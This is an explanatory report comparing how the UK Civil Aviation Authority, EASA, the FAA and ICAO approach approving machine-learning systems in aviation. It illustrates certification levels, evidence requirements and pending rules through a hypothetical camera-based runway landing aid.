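# Approving AI in aviation: the UK Civil Aviation Authority compared with EASA, the FAA and ICAO

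## Finding which authority and which rules apply

Civil aviation authorities decide whether an aircraft design and any onboard equipment that affects its safety may enter service. They built their methods around hardware and software that people write line by line. Manufacturers now want approval for systems that use artificial intelligence (AI), particularly machine learning (ML), in which developers fit a model to data instead of writing the software's rules by hand.

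The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) decides whether to approve AI in UK aviation. In the European Union, that decision belongs largely to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). The UK left EASA's system at the end of 2020, and the two authorities, which started from the same body of law, now prepare for AI separately. EASA has detailed technical papers and a first draft of rules. The CAA has a strategy and a set of principles, and has promised initial guidance by early 2027.

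Suppose a company has built a landing aid for aircraft. A camera in the aircraft's nose films the ground during the approach, an ML model finds the runway in each image, and the system works out how far the aircraft has drifted from the correct path. The pilot sees the result on a display and continues to fly by hand. The company trained the model on a large set of labelled runway images and froze it before delivery, so it does not change in service. Before the company can sell the system, it has to know who must approve it and under what law.

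### Who approves what

Where a company designs its product determines which authority it applies to first. A firm in Bristol applies to the CAA, a firm in Toulouse to EASA, and a firm in Seattle to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US authority. EASA certifies designs for all EU member states, while the states' own authorities do much of the everyday oversight of airlines and airports. If the Bristol firm wants to sell to French or American operators, it then asks EASA or the FAA for validation, in which one authority accepts another's certificate after a limited check of its own.

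The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, writes common rules that states put into their own law. It does not approve products. According to the Department for Transport's *Aviation Safety Regulatory Framework Targeted Stakeholder Consultation* (2025), ICAO has issued around 13,000 standards and recommended practices, in nineteen annexes to the Chicago Convention of 1944. States commit to implementing the standards. The recommended practices are less binding, but the UK generally implements them too unless it has a good reason not to. ICAO also audits how well each state oversees safety. None of the annexes is devoted to AI, so for now ICAO affects the landing aid only through the general airworthiness rules that every state shares.

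### How certification works, and which documents bind

Certification is an authority's formal finding that a product, organisation or person meets the applicable safety requirements. A new aircraft design receives a type certificate. The landing aid would go into aircraft whose designs already have type certificates, so its maker would normally seek a supplemental type certificate, which covers a change to an existing design.

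The process runs in much the same order in all three jurisdictions. The applicant describes the system and what it does. The authority sets the certification basis, which is the list of requirements this project has to meet. They then agree how the applicant will show that it meets each requirement, by analysis, laboratory testing or test flights. The applicant produces the evidence, and the authority examines it and issues a certificate if satisfied. Oversight continues afterwards because defects often appear only in service.

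Binding law is at the top of both the EU and UK systems. The main text in the EU is the Basic Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2018/1139, with more detailed regulations beneath it. Below the law is a large body of generally non-binding material. The Department for Transport describes acceptable means of compliance (AMC) as non-binding standards that create a presumption of compliance. An applicant who follows them can expect the authority to agree that it has met the rule, but applicants may also propose another method. Guidance material explains and interprets the rules. Certification specifications are technical standards that are also generally non-binding, but once an authority writes one into a project's certification basis, the applicant must meet it or show that its design is just as safe. The FAA similarly has binding federal regulations and non-binding advisory circulars.

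All three authorities can also write a special condition where existing rules do not cover a novel feature. A special condition is a requirement for one project and binds only the applicant who receives it. This is the tool most likely to matter to the landing aid, since the specifications for large aeroplanes predate ML.

Concept papers, roadmaps and strategies have no legal force. The CAA's AI strategy (2024) and the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) are plans for the authorities' own work. EASA's concept papers are more technical and closer to draft guidance. The landing aid's maker would still be unwise to ignore them, because an authority can borrow from such a paper when it drafts a special condition, and the borrowed text then binds the applicant.

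Authorities need new material for AI because of how they check software. Developers of airborne software usually follow DO-178C, an industry standard that the FAA, EASA and the CAA accept. The developers break down what the aircraft needs into requirements for the system and then for the software, and they write code to meet each requirement. A reviewer can trace a line of code to the requirement that justifies it and to the test that exercises it. Code that no requirement justifies counts as a defect.

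The landing aid's model does not fit this scheme. It consists of a great many numerical weights set during training, and no engineer can point to the ones that find the left edge of the runway. In a paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) acknowledged that the behaviour of such systems may be difficult to describe fully through the flow-down of requirements, and that it depends heavily on the training data. A reviewer could trace every line of the program that runs the model and still not know whether the model will find a wet runway at dusk. That evidence has to come chiefly from the data, the training process and the testing.

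### What Brexit changed

While the UK belonged to the EASA system, EU aviation regulations applied there directly. When it left, it copied them into domestic law and adapted them. The UK now has its own Basic Regulation (here, the UK Basic Regulation), with the same number as the EU one and most of the same structure. The chapter that set out EASA's tasks now sets out the CAA's. The landing aid's maker would approach the CAA under Article 77, which covers airworthiness certification.

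Later EU amendments do not automatically apply to this copy. The January 2026 edition of the Civil Aviation Authority's *UK Basic Regulation* (2023) lists only UK instruments among its revisions, including a 2024 change to the article on essential requirements and a set of amendments from 2025. If the European Commission added AI requirements to Regulation (EU) No 748/2012, which governs initial airworthiness, the UK regulation of the same number would not change until a UK minister amended it. The landing aid's maker would then face two different regulations with the same title.

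Ministers, not the CAA, can make that change. The Secretary of State for Transport inherited the Commission's powers to amend the detailed regulations and uses them through statutory instruments, a form of secondary legislation that goes before Parliament. The CAA advises and drafts proposals. The Department for Transport says amending a safety regulation takes more than 24 months on average.

Alongside the copied EU law, the UK has an older domestic system based on the Civil Aviation Act 1982 and the Air Navigation Order. It covers aircraft that EU law left to national authorities, such as home-built and very rare types. Each system runs to several thousand pages. The UK Basic Regulation applies to a landing aid in an airliner, but the Air Navigation Order may well apply to the same device in a home-built aeroplane.

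### How the EU AI Act reaches an aircraft

The EU also has a general AI law, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 (the AI Act), which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including many that serve as safety components of regulated products. The Act's cross-references show that it does not require aviation products containing AI to have a separate conformity assessment (a check against the Act's requirements) or a CE mark (the manufacturer's label declaring that goods meet EU rules), although summaries of the Act often say it does.

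Annex I of the EU AI Act lists EU product laws in two sections. The high-risk rules apply directly to products under Section A, such as toys and medical devices. Aviation is in Section B, together with cars, trains and ships' equipment. Under Article 2(2), nearly all of the Act does not apply to high-risk systems in Section B products. The articles that still apply mostly amend other laws, and they do not include the duties that normally fall on the maker of a high-risk system.

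Article 108, one of the surviving provisions, amends the Basic Regulation, beginning with Article 17 on airworthiness (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 108*). When the Commission adopts airworthiness rules about AI systems that are safety components, the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act "shall be taken into account". That section covers risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 108 does not extend the Act's provisions on conformity assessment and CE marking to aviation, because they are in other sections of Chapter III.

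The duty therefore falls on the Commission as a rule-maker. The landing aid's maker will feel the AI Act only through later aviation rules, and EASA will check compliance with those rules through its ordinary certification process. (Small drones do carry CE marks, but under the EU's drone regulations.)

As enacted in 2024, the Annex I entry for the Basic Regulation refers to unmanned aircraft and their parts, while Article 108 covers airworthiness rules in general. It is therefore arguable whether a pilot's landing aid falls within Annex I, but the high-risk duties do not apply directly to the device on either reading.

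The EU revised this arrangement in July 2026 with a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI. It extended the "taken into account" duty to seven more articles of the Basic Regulation, which cover aircrew training, air operations, aerodromes and air traffic controllers. The explainer *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* quotes a recital saying that the change operates "without interfering with existing governance, conformity assessment and enforcement mechanisms" in aviation. The same package moved machinery from Section A to Section B, but on stricter terms. The Commission must write machinery rules that reflect the high-risk requirements and duties such as incident reporting, and those rules must apply by 2 August 2028. For aviation, it need only take the requirements of one section into account, with no deadline, which leaves EASA and the Commission considerable room to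 fit them to existing practice.

The Omnibus also narrowed the term "safety component". Under Recital 7 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a system falls within the term only if its provider intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property. Systems intended solely for user assistance, automation or convenience fall outside it. The landing aid looks like a safety component if its maker presents it as a guard against landing off the runway's centreline, but it may not be one if the maker presents it purely as a convenience that spares the pilot some effort. The device would still need certification however the maker describes it, because aviation authorities ask what happens to the aircraft when a system fails or misleads the pilot.

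The Omnibus postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards were late, so many published dates for the Act are now out of date. Under the original timetable, the last of these rules would have applied from 2 August 2027. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment software, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I. Article 108 has applied since 27 July 2026. The landing aid's maker does not have to comply with anything new on any of these dates. It will have to when binding aviation rules on AI take effect, but the EU has not yet adopted any.

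EASA has started work on rules for AI. Its terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, plan a general framework first, then generic acceptable means of compliance (AMC) and guidance, then changes to the rules for each branch of aviation. They list seventeen regulations and regulatory frameworks that EASA intends to amend, beginning with initial airworthiness. The first product is Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, a public consultation on draft specifications for trustworthy AI. Until new rules are adopted, EASA would have to handle the landing aid under existing law and, most probably, a special condition.

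### The UK's sector-by-sector approach

The UK has no general AI statute. Since a 2023 white paper, government policy has been to give existing regulators shared principles to apply in their own fields. The applicant for the landing aid therefore has a shorter legal search, reading aviation law with no counterpart of Article 108 to follow. The EU amendment did not change the UK Basic Regulation. Some EU product law still applies in Northern Ireland, but the Northern Ireland Assembly's page tracking the Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, covers only the Omnibus's article on machinery, which suggests that the amendment does not enter UK law by that route either.

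UK law does not require a minister or the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) to write aviation rules on data governance or human oversight of AI. However, the CAA's *CAA Growth Duty report 2026* (2026) lists "proportionate initial regulatory guidance for AI in aviation" among the government's goals for the regulator, with a deadline of March 2027, the end of the 2026/27 financial year.

### The Civil Aviation Bill

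Clause 12 of the Civil Aviation (Consumer Protection and Regulatory Reform) Bill, now before the UK Parliament, would let the CAA make aviation safety and operations rules itself. Today the CAA drafts proposals and must wait for a minister to legislate. The Secretary of State would keep the existing powers and could reserve matters for ministers.

The House of Lords committee on delegated powers objected to that last power, according to the Department for Transport's memorandum on the Bill (2026). The committee said the government would have unconstrained freedom to decide which rules passed to the CAA and so escaped parliamentary procedure. The government conceded the point, and under amendments of 13 July 2026, Parliament must approve the regulations that reserve matters for ministers. The Secretary of State must weigh national security, the wider public interest and the interests of passengers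 when drawing up those regulations.

The Bill went to the House of Commons later that month, and a committee of MPs finished examining it on 20 October. The papers in the UK Parliament's *Civil Aviation (Consumer Protection and Regulatory Reform) Bill* (2026) show that MPs were still proposing amendments on 26 November, ahead of the remaining Commons stages. The CAA expects that the measures could become law in 2027.

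The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) argues that the reform would minimise divergence from international systems and so lower the cost of compliance. The argument is sound for differences caused by delay. If the Commission adopted AI rules for airworthiness in 2028 and the UK wanted to match them, the UK version would arrive in 2030 or later at the present average pace. Until then, the landing aid's maker would have to follow two sets of rules that nobody had meant to be different. Faster rulemaking would shorten that period, but it would not prevent differences that the CAA chooses, which could also take effect sooner.

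The Bill also matters less to the first ML applicants because the CAA can already publish AMC and guidance and impose special conditions without going to Parliament. Those documents would decide most of what the landing aid's maker has to prove. By late 2026, EASA had published much more for the applicant to work with than the CAA had, though hardly any of EASA's material is binding.

| Authority | Main AI document | Date | Legal force |
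|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | AI strategy | 2024 | None. Initial guidance is due by March 2027 |
| EASA | AI Roadmap 2.0 | May 2023 | None. A vision and action plan |
| EASA | AI Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | 3 June 2026 | None. Proposed technical guidance |
| EASA | NPA 2025-07 | 10 November 2025 | None yet. A draft for consultation |
| FAA | *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* | 2024 | None. A plan for the FAA's own work |
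| ICAO | No annex devoted to AI | – | States commit to putting ICAO's general standards into national law |

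## Classifying the system and building the evidence EASA asks for

The EU has no binding rules on AI in aviation yet, so the landing aid's maker has to work from EASA's concept paper on machine learning. EASA published the latest final version, Issue 02, in March 2024. Its 283 pages are mostly numbered objectives for applicants, with suggested ways to meet them. The objectives are not law, but when EASA published its *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* in 2023, it was already applying its earlier concept papers to certification projects through special conditions.

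Issue 02 covers models, like the landing aid's, that learn from data and stay frozen after approval. It also includes a worked example of a visual landing guidance system, from a project with the company Daedalean, so EASA has already tried its method on a similar product.

### Choosing the AI level

The maker starts by describing how pilots will use the device. Under Objective CO-04, the applicant "should define and document the ConOps for the AI-based ...". The ConOps, or concept of operations, sets out who uses the system, for which tasks and in what conditions. Under Objective CL-01, the applicant should then classify the system "with adequate justifications".

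The AI level depends on what the system does and how much authority the person keeps. The last column of this table applies EASA's definitions to different versions of the landing aid.

| AI level | What the system does | User's authority | Version of the landing aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps the user take in or analyse information | Full | Shows the drift from the approach path |
| 1B | Helps the user decide | Full | Recommends landing or going around |
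| 2A | Acts automatically while the user directs it | Full | Steers while the pilot monitors and can take over |
| 2B | Decides and acts under supervision, and can reallocate tasks with the user | Partial | Shares the flying and adjusts the split with the pilot during the approach |
| 3A | Decides and acts, with a person as safeguard | Limited, upon alerting | Lands a drone while a remote operator waits for alerts |
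| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | Not applicable | Lands with nobody overseeing it |

The device as designed is Level 1A. It becomes Level 2A if the maker connects it to the flight controls and lets it steer, even if the pilot chooses the runway, watches throughout and can take over at any time. If the maker only made it recommend when to go around, it would be Level 1B, because the pilot would still decide and act.

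The maker would be wise to plan for Level 2A, even if a conventional autopilot does the steering and the ML model only supplies a position. Issue 02 tells applicants to leave out tasks that belong to subsystems without ML, but it also treats those subsystems as parts of the wider AI-based system and tells applicants to assume the higher level when in doubt. The system's highest capability determines its level, so an aid that steers on only one approach in fifty is still Level 2A.

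EASA has since adjusted this scheme. Issue 02 called Level 2 "human-AI teaming", but the proposed Issue 03, released in June, calls it "cooperation and collaboration" (EASA, 2026). The FAA objects to describing AI as a teammate. EASA's September paper for Asia-Pacific regulators also lists a Level 0, for AI that gathers and analyses information without direct interaction with a user or any link to a decision. The landing aid is not Level 0, because the pilot reads its output and acts on it.

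### How much harm a failure could do

Aviation engineers measure danger with development assurance levels, not with the AI level. Level A is for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, B for hazardous failures, C for major ones and D for minor ones. Developers have to produce more evidence when the possible failure is more severe.

In Issue 02, EASA said it would initially accept supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, only at level C or below. For unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, it set the limit at level D. EASA explained that there was little operating experience and that nobody had yet settled how to meet some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels.

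This limit may matter more to the landing aid's maker than the AI level does. In clear daylight a pilot can look out of the window and ignore a wrong reading, so the maker has a reasonable case for level C or lower. In fog the pilot cannot check the guidance by looking outside, and an error close to the ground could kill everyone on board. The device would still be Level 1A, but EASA would probably not accept it for use in fog for now.

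Research on ML certification has reached about the same point. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) cite work showing that ML can fit conventional development processes up to level C in selected applications, including recognizing runway signs. They say standard verification methods are insufficient above level C.

The AI level and the assurance level determine how detailed the evidence must be. Every applicant must complete the full trustworthiness analysis, which describes the application and assesses its safety, security and ethics. EASA adjusts the rest, so a Level 2B aid, for example, would have to meet further objectives on communication between pilot and system, which matter much less at Level 1A.

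EASA wants the same proportionality for AI tools that approved organisations use in their own work. Suppose the maker uses AI to label its runway images. If people independently check every label, the tool may not need qualification, which is a formal assessment of the tool itself. If the maker relies on unchecked labels, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

### Operating conditions and data

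EASA asks for two descriptions of where and when the system will operate. The operational domain covers the whole system. The operational design domain (ODD) sets out the conditions for the part that contains the model, in enough detail to guide data collection.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) gives an ODD for a very similar system. The runway must have distinctive markings and be fully visible in the image. The aircraft must be inside only one runway's approach cone, which the researchers define with six parameters. The ODD also requires clear daylight and no adverse weather. The researchers chose these limits partly to suit the tool that generated their images.

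A commercial maker has a harder choice. A narrow operational design domain (ODD) makes the evidence easier to produce, but an aid that works only on clear days doesn't help pilots in bad weather, when they need it most.

The maker then has to show that its data cover the ODD. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) discusses two of the relevant objectives, DM-08 and LM-16. EASA wants evidence that there are no safety gaps within the ODD. One method it suggests is to divide the ODD into small cells and check the amount of data and the model's stability in each.

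The number of cells soon becomes a problem. Dividing each of six position parameters into five ranges gives 15,625 cells. Adding sun angle, visibility, runway surface and dirt on the lens, also with five ranges each, gives nearly 10 million. Many of those cells will describe combinations the company has never filmed.

The test data also have to be independent of the training data. If the maker picked its test images at random, pictures from the same approach would end up in both sets, and the model could score well on runways that were already in its training data. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* avoided this by splitting its data by runway.

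### Training and verifying the model

Learning assurance is EASA's process for showing that the data, the training and the resulting model are good enough for the intended function. It extends the conventional software process, which engineers often draw as a V with requirements on the left and tests on the right. EASA's version is a W, whose extra strokes cover preparing the data, training the model and verifying it. Engineers verify the model again after converting it to run on aircraft hardware, because the conversion can change its outputs.

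Generalisation and robustness get most of the attention. A model generalises if it performs well on data it has not seen, and it is robust if it keeps working under disturbances such as glare or a slightly shaken camera. According to Christensen and colleagues, EASA's objectives call for measurable bounds on generalisation and for evidence of stable behaviour across the whole ODD, including rare combinations of conditions. EASA admitted in Issue 02 that current technology might not yet meet some of its objectives.

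The EU-funded research project Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) worked on this gap. According to EASA, it studied practical methods and tools for assessing generalisation, the completeness and representativeness of data, and the robustness of algorithms and models. EASA planned to use the results to fill in the means of compliance that Issue 02 had left incomplete. The wider problem remains open, and a literature review cited by Christensen and colleagues concluded that no single method is sufficient at every level of criticality.

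### Why testing alone is not enough

Flying the landing aid many times and counting the failures works only up to a point. The following example uses invented figures to show where that limit is.

Suppose the maker wants to show that the device gives a dangerously wrong reading on fewer than 1 in 10,000 approaches. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent approaches is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np) when p is small. For 95% confidence that the rate is below p, that chance must be no more than 5%. This gives n ≈ 3/p, or 30,000 approaches without a failure. If one failure occurred, the maker would need about 47,000 approaches.

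That would be expensive but possible. For failures that could destroy a large airliner, however, the usual target is a probability of less than one in a billion per flight hour, and the same formula gives 3 billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take a thousand years to fly that many hours.

Even the 30,000 approaches are hard to collect, because they have to be independent. A two-minute approach filmed at 30 frames a second yields 3,600 images, but they all show the same runway in the same weather, so they count as closer to one trial than to 3,600. The sample also has to resemble real operations. If 1% of real approaches are to wet runways at dusk, 30,000 approaches will include only about 300 of them. With no failures in those 300, the maker can say only that the failure rate in those conditions is below about 1 in 100.

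Conventional software has the same problem, and authorities do not require a failure rate for it. EASA explains that safety assessments treat only hardware as subject to random failure. For software, they rely on a disciplined development process to keep errors rare and on the system's architecture to limit the damage from those that remain. Learning assurance is intended to apply the same discipline to trained models.

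The system's architecture can greatly reduce how often the landing aid shows the pilot a wrong reading. Suppose the device compares the model's answer with a satellite position and blanks the display when the two disagree. If the model is wrong on 1 approach in 10,000 and the check misses 1 error in 1,000, a wrong reading reaches the pilot on 1 approach in 10 million. The maker can test the two parts separately, with 30,000 approaches for the model and 3,000 deliberately inserted errors for the check. But multiplying the two rates is valid only if the model and the check fail independently. If both use the same runway database, one bad entry could make both fail.

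EASA also limits the credit an applicant can take for redundancy. In conventional systems, backups can justify a lower assurance level for individual items. Issue 02 does not allow this for items inside the "AI/ML constituent", the package of hardware and software that contains the model.

Engineers can get much stronger guarantees on some narrower problems. Christensen and colleagues worked on simplified collision-avoidance systems, in which a huge table lists the right advice for each combination of positions and speeds. They trained small neural networks to reproduce the tables, checked every entry, and stored the ones the networks got wrong in a separate lookup table. The best networks got at least 97% of the entries right, and the lookup table corrected the rest. For horizontal manoeuvres, the combined system was almost a thousand times smaller than the original table.

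This guarantee covers only the listed points, not the values between them. It also requires the right answer for every entry in advance. Nobody has a table of every possible picture of a runway, so the landing aid's maker cannot use the method for its vision model.

### Explanations, pilots and ethics

EASA wants people to understand how an AI system reached its result, but the explanation they need depends on their job. A pilot 200 feet above the ground has perhaps a second or two to take one in. An outline of the detected runway, drawn over the camera image, would show at once if the model had picked out a taxiway by mistake. Engineers and accident investigators have more time and want to know what happened inside the model.

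In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), researchers trained a model to locate key points on a runway and then studied its internal representation of the scene. They propose that a model should at least separate content from style (roughly, the runway's shape from the lighting) and base its predictions largely on content. They describe the work as a first concrete piece of the evidence that EASA's guidance demands. How to provide the rest for neural networks is still an open problem.

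Under Objective CO-05, the applicant "should document how end users' inputs are collected and accounted for". EASA suggests involving representatives of the end users, such as pilots, from planning through to certification.

One reason is that people can trust a system too much or too little. EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself. After seeing 500 correct readings, a pilot may stop checking them against the view outside. The maker's case for a lower assurance level in daylight assumes that pilots check, so the maker needs evidence from realistic trials that they keep checking.

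The ethics assessment uses questions that EASA adapted from an EU checklist, under seven headings including privacy, fairness and accountability. Fairness between groups of people is hardly an issue for a landing aid, but privacy is, because recordings that help the maker monitor its device can also show how individual pilots fly. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that companies should use such data only with pilots' collective consent.

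### Monitoring after approval

EASA expects the maker to keep collecting evidence once the aid is in service. The maker would record how the aid performs, investigate incidents and watch for signs of decline. Performance might decline because an airport installs new lighting that wasn't in the model's training data, or because a lens clouds with age. The aid should also detect when it is outside its ODD, so that it can warn the pilot instead of presenting a wrong answer as reliable.

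The model would not be allowed to adapt to any of this during flight. EASA told Halldale that its proposal does not permit continuous learning in certified environments. The maker would have to retrain the model offline and introduce the new version through a controlled, documented change. Some of the earlier test evidence may not apply to that version.

### From guidance to rules

EASA is turning this guidance into rules through rulemaking task RMT.0742, which is based on Issue 02. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), the first draft, NPA 2025-07, covers AI that helps people or cooperates with them, and sets common standards for its assurance, human factors and ethics. Comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not yet responded to them.

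A second NPA will set out the changes to the rules for each branch of aviation. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that EASA planned to issue it in 2026, but as of September EASA had not done so. It will probably affect the landing aid more directly than the first NPA, because it should connect the general standards to the airworthiness rules under which the maker applies.

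The technical guidance has moved ahead of the rulemaking. EASA took comments until 12 August 2026 on the proposed Issue 03, the last concept paper planned under Roadmap 2.0. It adds Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and error) and symbolic AI (which reasons from explicit rules and knowledge). These additions change little for a frozen model that advises a pilot, but they would matter if the company wanted to use reinforcement learning in a simulator to train a model to land, or to build a version for aircraft with nobody on board.

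### Objections to the proposal

The European Cockpit Association worries that EASA's proposal could give AI too much power. It told Halldale that humans must remain the sole decision-makers and warned against any framework that could be read as giving AI even limited authority in safety-critical work. It also considers "black box" systems unsuitable if people cannot understand or trace their inputs, processing and decisions.

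The landing aid at Level 1A gives the pilot information and takes no decisions, so the first objection hardly applies to it. The second could rule it out altogether, because nobody can fully trace how a deep neural network finds a runway in an image. A strict reading of the association's test would exclude every such model. EASA accepts in Issue 02 that applicants may not always be able to explain how a model works internally, and it asks them to reduce the remaining risk by other means, such as an independent check on the output. EASA and the association both want AI to be at least as safe as the systems it joins or replaces, but they disagree about whether testing and safeguards can make up for only partly understanding a model.

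Developers, by contrast, worry that the process will be too burdensome. Christensen and colleagues describe a mismatch between ML development, in which teams repeatedly adjust data and models, and aviation standards, which are built around documents and fixed stages. According to a broad survey they cite, this incompatibility is a central obstacle to using AI in aviation.

EASA's answer, given to Halldale, is that its approach is proportionate, so low-risk applications can advance more quickly while the most critical uses face stronger safety and oversight measures. It says the limits on criticality and in-service learning are deliberate and keep the early risks manageable. Proportionality would help the maker of a simple office tool more than the maker of the landing aid. Even at Level 1A and assurance level C, a small company would have to define an ODD, show that its data cover it, and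 produce evidence on generalisation and robustness using methods that researchers are still developing.

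## Preparing the case for the CAA and the FAA

If the landing aid's maker has worked through EASA's objectives, it already has much of the evidence it will need for the CAA and the FAA. But neither the CAA's strategy nor the FAA's roadmap contains a comparable set of objectives, so the maker has to find out from each authority what it will accept.

### The CAA's strategy

The CAA's strategy of November 2024 has three parts. CAP 3064 is an overview, CAP 3064A covers AI in the aviation industry, and CAP 3064B covers the CAA's own use of AI. In CAP 3064A, the CAA (2024) organised its work up to 2028 into three "pillars". It planned to study what companies are building, use the findings to choose which regulatory questions to explore, and develop the skills to review its rules. The pillars describe the CAA's own preparations, so the maker can't learn from them how many runway images are enough.

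CAP 3064A gives some idea of how the CAA would treat an application. The CAA will use existing regulation wherever possible, and would rather adjust its guidance and AMC than wait for new legislation. It would probably assess the software system that contains the AI model, together with that system's intended function, rather than certify the model directly. The maker would therefore seek approval for the landing aid as a whole, and could not expect a certificate for the model that it could reuse in another product.

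In the overview, the CAA (2024) called EASA's roadmap "mature" and described the FAA as still developing its guidelines. The CAA did not adopt EASA's method, but it expected some EU requirements to reach British products indirectly, because international industry standards may incorporate parts of the EU AI Act.

The CAA also wants to help shape ICAO's position on AI. It acknowledged that the UK needs its own position to influence the international debate, but the strategy lacks a detailed technical one.

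### Five principles for trust

The strategy builds on the five principles in the CAA's *Building Trust in AI* (2024): safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness and bias; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development wrote the original versions, and the UK government proposed similar ones for all its regulators.

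Transparency could cause the maker the most trouble. The CAA says it may refuse to approve a high-risk system that is not sufficiently explainable, and that the standard will change as methods improve. It does not say how much explanation is sufficient. EASA has no precise measure either, though it lets applicants make up for gaps with other safeguards. The maker should ask the CAA early whether an outline of the detected runway and an independent check on the output would be enough.

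The CAA applies contestability, the ability to dispute what an AI system has done, to outcomes rather than to every output. Its example is a system that adjusts an aircraft's control surfaces every nanosecond. Nobody could dispute a billion outputs a second, but people should be able to question a sharp turn to avoid another aircraft, especially after an incident. For the landing aid, this is a good reason to record the camera images and the readings, so that investigators can work out why it showed the pilot a wrong position.

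### Matching the CAA's terms to EASA's Levels

*Speaking a Common Language* (CAA, 2024) distinguishes between automation, autonomy and AI, which people often confuse. Automation is the use of technology to reduce the need for human intervention. Autonomy describes how much oversight and control people keep over a system. AI is one way to automate a task, but engineers can build highly autonomous systems without it.

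The CAA took its autonomy scale, which runs from 0 to 5, from the Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems, a group of regulators that drafts model rules, mainly for drones. The CAA does not match this scale to EASA's AI Levels, so the matches below are approximate.

| Version of the landing aid | EASA AI Level | Nearest level on the CAA's scale |
|---|---|---|
| Shows the drift from the approach path | 1A | 1, assisted operation |
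| Recommends landing or going around | 1B | 1, assisted operation |
| Steers while the pilot monitors | 2A | 3, supervised automation |
| Shares the flying and adjusts the split | 2B | 2 or 3, depending on the split |
| Lands a drone while a remote operator waits for alerts | 3A | 4, manage by exception |
| Lands with nobody overseeing it | 3B | 5, full automation |

The CAA's and EASA's level numbers are easy to confuse. "Level 3" on the CAA's scale could mean an aid that steers while the pilot watches, but in EASA's scheme it means a system with little or no real-time human intervention. The CAA's scale also covers automation of any kind, so a conventional autopilot has a CAA level but no EASA AI Level.

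The two schemes also have different purposes. EASA uses its Levels to help decide which objectives an applicant must meet. The CAA says that the degree of human control does not correspond to the level of risk, and it attaches no evidence requirements to its scale. The maker therefore can't use the landing aid's Level 1 classification to argue that it needs less evidence in the UK.

### What an applicant can use in the UK today

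The maker can apply now under the existing airworthiness rules, and the CAA can write a special condition for whatever those rules do not cover. The maker can also get early advice from the CAA's Innovation Hub, which runs supervised trials of new technology, known as sandboxes. This advice can expose gaps in the rules before the maker has spent much on testing, but it does not replace certification.

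The UK material has no AI-specific technical objectives like EASA's. A sensible manufacturer would offer the CAA the evidence it prepared for EASA as a proposed method and ask what is missing. The CAA's strategy allows this, but the CAA has not promised to accept such evidence.

In a letter to three ministers dated 9 February 2026, *Enabling Safe AI-Driven Innovation in UK Aviation*, the CAA's chair, Sir Stephen Hillier, said the CAA had made AI in aerospace a strategic priority for 2026/27. The CAA would first update its "technology landscape", a survey of how the industry uses AI and what it plans to do next. Hillier expected this work to finish in September 2026, and the CAA's July growth report lists the same deadline. Initial guidance for each of the CAA's functions would follow in early 2027, as appropriate.

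On its AI web page, the CAA describes a related programme to find gaps and overlaps between its rules, those of other UK regulators and international approaches. The maker should watch that page for the updated landscape and the guidance.

Hillier described the British guidance as "initial" and "proportionate", and said it would build on existing frameworks. That suggests it will mainly explain how current rules apply to AI, perhaps with some new expectations, rather than provide a full set of tests for data and models. The maker probably shouldn't expect anything as extensive as EASA's 283 pages. An early explanation would still be useful, particularly if it settled how much explainability the CAA wants.

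The UK also has to settle in law who takes over the pilot's duties when there is no pilot. The CAA and the Department for Transport asked the Law Commission of England and Wales, an independent body that recommends legal reforms, to review the question. Its review focused on drones, electric air taxis and new air traffic systems, and it published its final report in May 2026. The recommendations went to the Secretary of State and do not change the law by themselves. They hardly affect a landing aid that leaves the pilot flying by hand, but would matter if the maker wanted to sell a version that lands an aircraft with nobody on board.

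### The FAA's roadmap

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, has seven principles:

- Work within the existing aviation system.
- Focus on safety.
- Avoid personifying AI.
- Distinguish learned AI from learning AI.
- Introduce AI incrementally.
- Gain experience with lower-risk uses first.
- Use industry standards where they fit.

The FAA's roadmap leaves the wider ethics of AI out of scope, whereas EASA requires an ethics assessment and the CAA has principles on fairness and redress. The FAA does deal with bias where it affects safety. For example, a device that monitors pilots' health would have to work for pilots of every ethnicity.

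The FAA expects its current regulations to be adequate for learned AI. They require a system to perform its intended function without creating an unacceptable hazard, and they don't specify the technology. However, the FAA says the existing guidance on software and complex hardware is inadequate, because designers cannot trace a model's weights back to requirements.

The plan is to separate the trained model from the equipment that runs it. Engineers would treat the model as a mathematical function and check it with new methods, but they could check the surrounding software and hardware largely with conventional ones.

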